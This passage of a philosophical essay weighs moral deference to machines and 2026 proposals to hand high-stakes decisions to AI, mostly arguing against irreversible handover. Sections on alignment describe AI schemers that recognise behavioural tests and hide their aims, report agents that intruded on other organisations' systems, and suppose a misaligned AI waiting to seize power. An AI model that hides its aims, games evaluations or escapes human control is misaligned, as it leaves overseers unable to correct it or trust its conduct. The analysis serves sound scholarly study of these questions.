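Making decisions plausibly develops abilities people need, though the evidence is uneven. This gives a country reason to keep some experts in practice and to involve citizens in public decisions, but it doesn't justify giving any defendant a worse decision.

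### Taking moral answers on trust

It seems odder to ask a friend whether abortion is wrong and simply believe the answer than to believe a doctor about a lump. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), the philosopher Sarah McGrath discusses cases in which one person takes another's word on the moral question itself, not just on facts that bear on it. If moral questions have correct answers and some people know them better than others, it is puzzling that we shouldn't take their word for those answers, as we take a doctor's word about medicine.

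Alison Hills offers an explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat and begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend and believes him when he says it is. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. If someone asked her about leather shoes, she would have to go back to her friend. Hills thinks people need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to have a good character.

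McGrath has also pointed out that moral advisers are hard to check. A farmer can compare flood warnings with what the river does, but people can only compare moral advice with their own moral views. This makes it hard to justify trusting a machine's values because of its record.

The philosopher David Enoch defends taking moral advice on trust in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). If you follow your own view when you know that somebody else judges a moral question more reliably, you expose other people to a greater risk that you will wrong them. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to keep treating a patient who can't speak. The understanding she gains by working it out herself benefits mainly her, while the patient suffers if she gets it wrong. So Hills may well be right that something is missing when people defer, but insisting on having it would often be selfish.

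People can also understand a conclusion without reaching it alone. A student whose teacher explains why slavery is wrong can come to see it for herself. A machine that gave its reasons and answered objections could teach in the same way, and the doctor might understand her decision better than if she had made it unaided. The loss is serious only when the machine can't explain its answer or people don't ask it to.

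Robert Sparrow's objection goes further, because no explanation could answer it. In *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), he draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it. "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not," he writes, in a passage Susienka quotes. An engineer can hand a calculation to a colleague, but a son who wonders whether to move his mother into a nursing home can't hand over the question like that, because he is the one who will have to face her. He may also take advice more seriously from a friend who has nursed a dying parent than from someone who says the same words without similar experience.

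This describes well how people face their own dilemmas, but it doesn't show that a machine's advice is mistaken. It also fits official decisions poorly. If the right sentence depended on the judge's own life, two offenders who committed the same crime could properly get different sentences, which the law tries to prevent.

Sparrow's point does apply to decisions that citizens make together. If a country let a machine decide whether to go to war, its citizens would still be responsible for letting it decide. They would owe the people they bombed an explanation, and it would not be enough to say that the machine is usually right. They would therefore need to understand the machine's reasons, even if its judgement was better than theirs.

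## Proposals to hand high-stakes decisions to AI

In 2026 several writers proposed a handover, in which humans would deliberately transfer most high-stakes decisions to AI, not just the decision to go to war. People would build AI that judges better than they do, check it carefully and then let it govern.

The fullest case is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. The argument has four steps:

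1. AI systems can come to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed.
2. The decisions ahead matter so much that mistakes could cost most of the value the future might hold.
3. If people only consult wise AI systems, they will often ignore the advice that matters most.
4. So people should let wise AI systems make most high-stakes decisions.

### Virtue, intelligence and speed

The claim about virtue is that evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas engineers can aim directly at honesty and compassion. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI models are already friendlier and more reflective than people, and would generally prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's model, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to do the job. But a chatbot answering a question about a war doesn't have to manage generals or win an election, so a sensible answer is weak evidence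 of how it would govern. AI agents with more freedom have behaved worse. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, mentions incidents in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems.

Speed matters because a new technology might create a threat that people must answer faster than they can think. This is a good reason to let machines act within limits that people set beforehand, as when stock exchanges automatically halt trading because prices plunge, but a weaker reason to let machines set the limits. The decisions that Bentham's Bulldog considers most important concern the resources of distant space, which nobody could reach for a very long time. Somebody might still make those decisions early and badly, for example by claiming all the resources, but a temporary ban on such claims would give people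 time to think.

The second step depends on a comparison of three futures. In an optimal world, whoever controls resources uses them according to the right values. In a compromise world, they follow a compromise among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, which resembles the present one, nobody aims at any particular set of values. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the optimal one, and the unguided world less than a tenth of that, or under 1 percent of the optimal world's value. Reflective AI would probably achieve the optimal world if there are objective moral truths and the compromise world if there are none. If humans kept control, the result would be the unguided world.

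These gaps are so large because plausible moral theories differ sharply on what to do with great power. Totalists judge a population by adding up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Suppose a civilisation can create 1,000 people with a welfare of 2 each, and the threshold is 5. A totalist would count this as a gain of 2,000, but a critical-level theorist would count it as a loss of 3,000, since each person falls 3 short of the threshold. Philosophers who specialise in this question still disagree about it.

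If there are no moral truths to find, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AI act as a parliament of moral theories, giving each theory seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection. Before the handover, humans would still have to decide how the AI should predict that reflection and which deals between theories to allow. Those choices could determine whether the 1,000 people ever exist, so they are among the highest-stakes decisions.

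Bentham's Bulldog expects people to persist in their worst errors even when they get good advice. Past societies tortured prisoners and enslaved foreigners, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. Most people have never thought about the suffering of wild animals and might not care if a superintelligent machine told them it was a disaster. The errors that remain are also the ones people most resist correcting, because they have already corrected the ones they minded less. Letting humans veto a wise AI would therefore be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

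Carlsen and the beginner agree about what counts as winning, but a citizen who vetoes a plan to reshape the world's forests for the sake of wild animals may understand the plan perfectly and want something else. Her veto does harm if she is wrong about what matters, but no one can establish that she is wrong without first settling the moral question.

### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over most critical decisions to any current AI, and sets six conditions for doing so.

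| Condition | What people should look for first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, from its conduct when it could misbehave or from tools that reveal its motives |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, some views that people don't hold, and a willingness to change its mind |
| No lock-in | Readiness to revise its values in the light of new evidence |
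| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough for the decisions it is to make, and immense superiority before it makes most of them |
| Testing | Success in lower-stakes work such as running a company, then a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with it |

Alignment is hard to verify because an AI that wanted power would have reason to behave well until it gained that power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 candidate systems are schemers with hidden aims and the other 700 are honest. A behavioural test passes 99 percent of the honest systems, but also 90 percent of the schemers, because they usually recognise the test. The systems that pass are then 693 honest ones and 270 schemers, so a system that passes has a 28 percent chance of being a schemer. Repeating the test hardly helps if the same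 schemers recognise it every time.

A tool that read motives from an AI's inner workings would do better. If it caught 80 percent of the schemers and wrongly failed 5 percent of the honest systems, 60 schemers and 665 honest systems would pass, and the risk that a passing system was a schemer would fall to about 8 percent. People might accept that risk in a machine that plans clinics, because they can replace it, but it seems far too high for a ruler they can't remove.

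Bentham's Bulldog is confident that people will eventually know whether they have solved alignment, and remarks that in 500 years they will either know or be dead. But survival would not show that they had solved it, because a misaligned machine might leave people alone for centuries if it needed them or if they were not yet in its way.

To test whether an AI meets the condition about philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether it is better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers can recognise a valid argument or a clever objection. But the point of a handover is to act on moral conclusions that people would otherwise reject, and when the AI reaches one, philosophers may be unable to tell whether it is a discovery or a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog would then ask the AI whether its conclusion is objectively true, relying on the philosophers' earlier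 judgement that it is good at philosophy. An AI that was subtly wrong about ethics could pass the philosophers' test and then sincerely answer that its mistaken conclusion was true.

### A decision that people may be unable to reverse

Bentham's Bulldog takes seriously the objection that handing power to AI is irreversible, but thinks human rule has the same fault, since people have kept terrible institutions going for centuries. Bentham's Bulldog therefore questions whether leaving power with humans, when it may later pass to AI, is safer than giving it to AI, when it may later pass back.

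People who keep control this year can still give it to a machine next year, but if they give it to a machine far more capable than they are, they can recover it only if the machine lets them. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an early handover ought to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. If people could really use that process, humans would still be supreme, because they would keep ultimate control even after delegating a great deal. The proposal departs from human supremacy only later, when people can no longer take the power back.

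The enormous stakes are also a reason for patience. On Bentham's Bulldog's guesses, if the optimal world is worth 1,000 points, the unguided world is worth at most 10. If it is worth the full 10 and a failed handover is worth 0, a handover that might lead to the optimal world is a better bet than permanent human rule as long as its chance of success exceeds 1 percent. Few people would take a 99 percent risk of ruin on such grounds, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose it. If failure is as bad as success is good, at minus 1,000 points, the chance of success has to exceed 50.5 percent.

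Both sums assume that people must choose now. If another century of research would raise the chance of success from 60 to 99 percent, waiting would add 390 points, even if failure scores nothing. A century is a tiny part of a future that could last millions of years, so anyone who values the future that highly should be willing to wait, unless waiting is itself dangerous. It might be if a less careful company or government would build its own machine in the meantime.

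### Five versions of a handover

The blogger Scott Alexander defends the general idea of handing high-stakes decisions to AI in an October 2026 essay, *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander distinguishes this idea from "successionism", the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism, but it has a few defenders, such as Ginevra Davis, who has described humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to a larger one. Supporters of a handover still put human interests first, but think that AI systems in positions of control might serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

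Parekh describes five versions, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God, and places them on a scale from present human government to God. The name Kemalist AI recalls Turkey, where generals who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's republic removed elected governments several times. A night-watchman state only protects people from force and fraud. An AI confined to that job would leave schools, taxes and hospitals to human politicians, so it would not make most high-stakes decisions. But if humans couldn't dismiss it, they would lose final authority over security.

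According to the writer Ruxandra Teslo in *Handing over humanity* (2026), Alexander seems to prefer the last version, in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that an AI is fully aligned. She adds that concrete accounts of life after a handover are scarce, and calls *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete one. This vagueness is a problem for anyone asked to agree to a handover, because a voter who would accept an AI president for four years might refuse an AI god.

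### Who could agree to it

Teslo writes in her essay that an employee of a leading AI company told her he saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but he hoped the AI would be benevolent. She objects that people would live comfortably but no longer decide their civilisation's direction. She can't see what democracy would mean under such rule, how people would remain useful to one another, or when most of humanity would consent to it.

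Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already hand over power when they elect representatives, that we bar children from voting, and that we don't ask people who know nothing about cancer which treatments to develop. On this view, perhaps voting matters only for its results. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. A permanent handover to AI would exclude every human, and Estlund's objection that knowing better does not make anyone the boss applies fully to it.

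Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to what people would want if they thought harder. If you are about to drink a glass of poison, you have a reason to stop, because you would want to stop if you knew what it was. Similarly, if wiser versions of ourselves would accept the AI's plan, we have a reason to accept it now. This may be right about our reasons, but it doesn't give anyone else permission to act on them. A surgeon may not operate without asking, even on a patient who would agree if she understood more.

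Current opinion suggests that most people would say no, at least in the United States. The most direct evidence is a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, which Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports. It asked about the futures that people in Silicon Valley regard as good and found that Americans do not share their enthusiasm. The other polls concern AI in general:

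- Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys, all of which lean negative. In the one by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent more excited than concerned.
- Hendrix collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.
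- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters in another survey opposed companies' building superintelligent systems.
- Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, describes a poll whose respondents wanted a part in decisions about the technology.

Someone who wants slower progress might still accept a carefully tested AI government in 2060. In the 2021 poll that Susienka cites, over half of Europeans would have replaced some of their legislators with AI. Unpopularity doesn't prove that a handover would be wrong, but supporters who base their case on people's free choice can't go ahead while people refuse.

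A majority vote for a handover to AI would not settle the matter for those who voted against it. If 60 percent of eight billion people voted in favour, the other 3.2 billion would come under a ruler they had rejected. People who lose a vote usually have to accept the result partly because they may win the next one, and after an irreversible handover there might not be another vote.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of governments and AI companies, and influence how fast companies develop AI. If it had 1,000 members, each would represent eight million people who had never met or chosen them. Such an assembly could reasonably tell companies to wait, because a later assembly could reverse that decision, but it would need far greater authority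 to give away everyone's power permanently.

Nobody can ask future people whether they would accept a handover to AI. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years, because the living had no right to bind the next generation. Few countries follow his advice, but later generations can repeal the laws they inherit. Similarly, a guardian may spend a child's money on her education but may not sign away her right to control the rest when she grows up. Bentham's Bulldog can answer that human rule also imposes on future people, who may inherit our moral errors. But if they also inherit the power to govern, they can correct those errors or choose a handover themselves.

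Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for other galaxies, so they might give up little that they want. But whoever controlled everything outside the solar system could presumably take the solar system too. Humans would govern themselves only as long as the AI allowed it, which is what Pettit means by domination.

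Some people may also make the choice before anyone else can. Alexander has defended a "plan C", in which companies that care about safety build extremely powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, work on making it safe, and release it at the last moment. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is effectively the same as an openly domineering race for power, because in both cases a small group decides that it is good enough to go first. Plan C is not Alexander's first choice, and he still supports campaigning for a global pause, as Mowshowitz acknowledges in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026).

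### Whether opponents have another plan

The writer Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks many people in the AI industry accept a handover without wanting one. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he urged his audience to reject a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said it is a consensus only "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own. His team at OpenAI aims to work out how a free society should change to preserve individual rights and agency, as he explains in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026).

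Campaigners have made similar demands in public. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about the dangers of AI, published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Under five headings, the declaration calls for keeping humans in control, preventing anyone from gathering too much power, protecting human experience, protecting human freedom and agency, and holding AI companies to account. Ekō's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a campaign to collect a million signatures for it.

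The limit on concentrated power matters as much as human control, because humans would still be in charge if a machine obeyed five company directors. None of the headings specifies how much control humans must have, so a supporter could sign and still let machines decide most individual cases.

On 25 November Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at leading AI companies were increasingly criticising the idea that people should let superintelligent machines make some decisions for them. Axios described the idea as common at Anthropic, though the critics had not publicly named the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the article in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), calls this framing uncharitable because people give AI some decision-making power whenever they let it write code. He also takes "top AI executives" to mean largely OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

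Dario Amodei denies that he wants people to surrender their free will, and Mowshowitz finds this consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to an exception was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubts Anthropic fully approved. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has also disowned the silent consensus.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Connor Williams argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview, and Parekh notes that Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines look after humans, as the closest picture of a good future. But predicting a handover is different from planning one, and liking the Culture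 novels is weak evidence of what policy Amodei supports. His denial is also weak evidence, because the view is so unpopular. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some kind of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies, but she bases this on conversations, not a survey.

Bentham's Bulldog praises the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it intends Claude to have. In it, Anthropic hopes that, if there is a true, universal ethics, Claude will be good by that standard. A company can want an AI to be good without wanting it to rule, just as parents can want a child to be good without wanting the child to rule, though critics might read Anthropic's hope as preparation for handing power to AI.

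Other companies have promised to keep humans in control. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

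Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but argues that most opponents have no stable alternative. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI. He says most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want a handover, so they speak vaguely of doing something democratic and hope that a solution will emerge.

The worry about stability comes from competition. Suppose two companies use equally capable AI, but only one requires a human to approve every major decision. If the humans are slower and less accurate than the AI, that company loses customers to the other. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" has observed that organisations which hand more of themselves over to machines tend to succeed, whatever their original goals. Bentham's Bulldog expects the same pressure to eventually remove humans from important decisions. Countries that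 feared losing a war would feel this pressure even more strongly.

This gives people reason to expect a handover, but not to welcome it. Governments have stopped profitable practices by binding every competitor at once. Employing children lowered factories' costs, for example, but many countries ended the practice with laws that covered all factories, so those that complied were not put at a disadvantage. Binding rival states is much harder because no government has authority over them.

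Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, proposes using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI systems and keep dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. Mowshowitz objects that this requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one. Altman and Brockman's proposal tries to set such a cap. They suggest measuring how well a model predicts text, so the limits would protect human control only if text prediction reliably tracks what a model can do. Rivals in other countries would also have to accept the limits.

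The charge has force against people who want to build superintelligence quickly and also keep control of it, but less against those who would stop first. It also doesn't apply to much of the current dispute about courts and hospitals, where governments can require a human to hear an appeal without worrying about competition from foreign courts.

A handover could happen without anyone deciding on it. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, warns that AI companies may gradually hand their own research over to AI, and wants them to report to government how much of it they have automated. Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handover to include some distinct steps, such as giving AI control of the legal system, at which people could check whether the six conditions were met. But by then, people might depend on AI too much to refuse.

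### Whether human supremacy wrongs AI minds

So far the only people with a complaint have been human. But if some AI systems have minds, keeping humans in charge for ever might wrong them:

1. Whoever has the qualities on which dignity rests has dignity, whatever species they belong to or material they are made of.
2. Some AI systems may come to have those qualities.
3. Anyone with dignity who lives permanently under a government has a claim to a say in it.
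4. So a government that excluded those systems for ever would wrong them.

Kant supports the first premise, because he based dignity on rational nature and thought that the moral law binds all rational beings, not just human ones. His support for the second is less clear. He required the ability to give oneself moral rules, and philosophers would dispute whether a machine gives itself moral rules if a company trained its values into it.

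In *Human Rights without Human Supremacism* (2018), the philosopher Will Kymlicka criticises theorists who base human rights on humanity's superiority to animals. Supremacism in this sense is a belief about humans' rank, and someone could defend human supremacy over decisions without holding it. Kymlicka thinks the doctrine is philosophically weak because no ability that supposedly sets humans above animals is shared by all humans. He also thinks it harms the people it is meant to protect, citing psychological research in which people who drew a sharper line between humans and animals were more inclined to dehumanise immigrants.

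Kymlicka is concerned with the treatment of animals, and he would base rights on the vulnerability of beings who experience their own lives. A cow plainly meets that standard, but an AI meets it only if it has subjective experience. His argument therefore removes one reason for denying rights to machines without showing that any machine should have them.

Bentham's Bulldog makes a political case that handing decisions to AI would follow from liberal principles. Almost all the minds that will ever exist may be digital, because computers could run so many of them. If people gave these minds ordinary political rights, digital minds would soon outnumber human voters and make nearly all decisions. In a world full of digital minds, people could prevent this only by denying them the vote. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that AI rule would greatly benefit billions of beings for every human who lost power,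 and thinks this holds even if digital minds are unlikely to be possible, because there could be so many of them.

The trouble with this reasoning is that a large enough number of AI systems can outweigh any doubt about whether they have minds. Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and a billion AI systems, with a 1 percent chance that all the systems have minds and a 99 percent chance that none do. If each system therefore counts for a hundredth of a vote, the systems together have 10 million votes, as many as the humans. In the likely case that they have no minds, people will have given half of their voting power to things that want nothing, or in practice to whoever designed them.

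Uncertainty about whether AIs have minds is a better reason to protect them than to give them power. A law against training methods that might cause an AI to suffer would have drawbacks, but people could repeal it if they learned that no AI can suffer. If people gave AIs a majority of the votes, they might be unable to take it back.

Giving AI systems the vote is also difficult because they can be copied. In a country with ten million voters, a company could run ten million and one copies of a model that favours lower taxes on the company, and outvote every human by the next morning. Humans also create new voters, but children take 18 years to grow up and often disagree with their parents. It is unclear whether one voter should be the trained model, each running copy or each conversation, and a conversation that ends after ten minutes has little stake in a five-year government. Carl Shulman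 and Nick Bostrom warned in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that ignoring digital minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity.

A defender of AI minds could reply that a copy with experiences of its own has done nothing to forfeit its rights. That seems fair, but it supports restricting how many minds companies may create, which Bentham's Bulldog would regulate tightly anyway, because a mind that is never created has no vote to lose. Someone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible may regret the lost value, but nobody has been denied their rights.

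A right to protection is also different from a right to power. A tourist arrested abroad has a right to a fair trial but no right to vote there. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson argue that even domesticated animals should count as citizens, but with humans representing their interests. Bentham's Bulldog relies on this distinction in arguing for a handover, assuming that humans would have little to complain about if they lost power to rulers who treated them well. If so, the same is true of AI minds under humans who treat them well. And if losing all power would wrong AI minds even under kind rulers, it would wrong humans too.

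Bentham's Bulldog would answer that humans are unlikely to treat digital minds well, and fears cruelty to them on a cosmic scale more than their lack of a vote. History gives this some support, since men who claimed to represent their wives and servants often did so badly. Mill warned that rulers tend to overlook the interests of people who have no share in power. If AI systems were conscious, reasoned as well as people and asked for a say, human officials who permanently refused them one would be defending something like a caste system.

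AI minds could have a say without having a majority. New Zealand has reserved seats in its parliament for Māori voters since 1867. A country could similarly give AI minds a fixed share of seats, however many copies existed, and the power to block laws that affected only AI minds. This would be a limited exception to human supremacy, because humans would no longer have the last word on those laws but would still make most high-stakes decisions.
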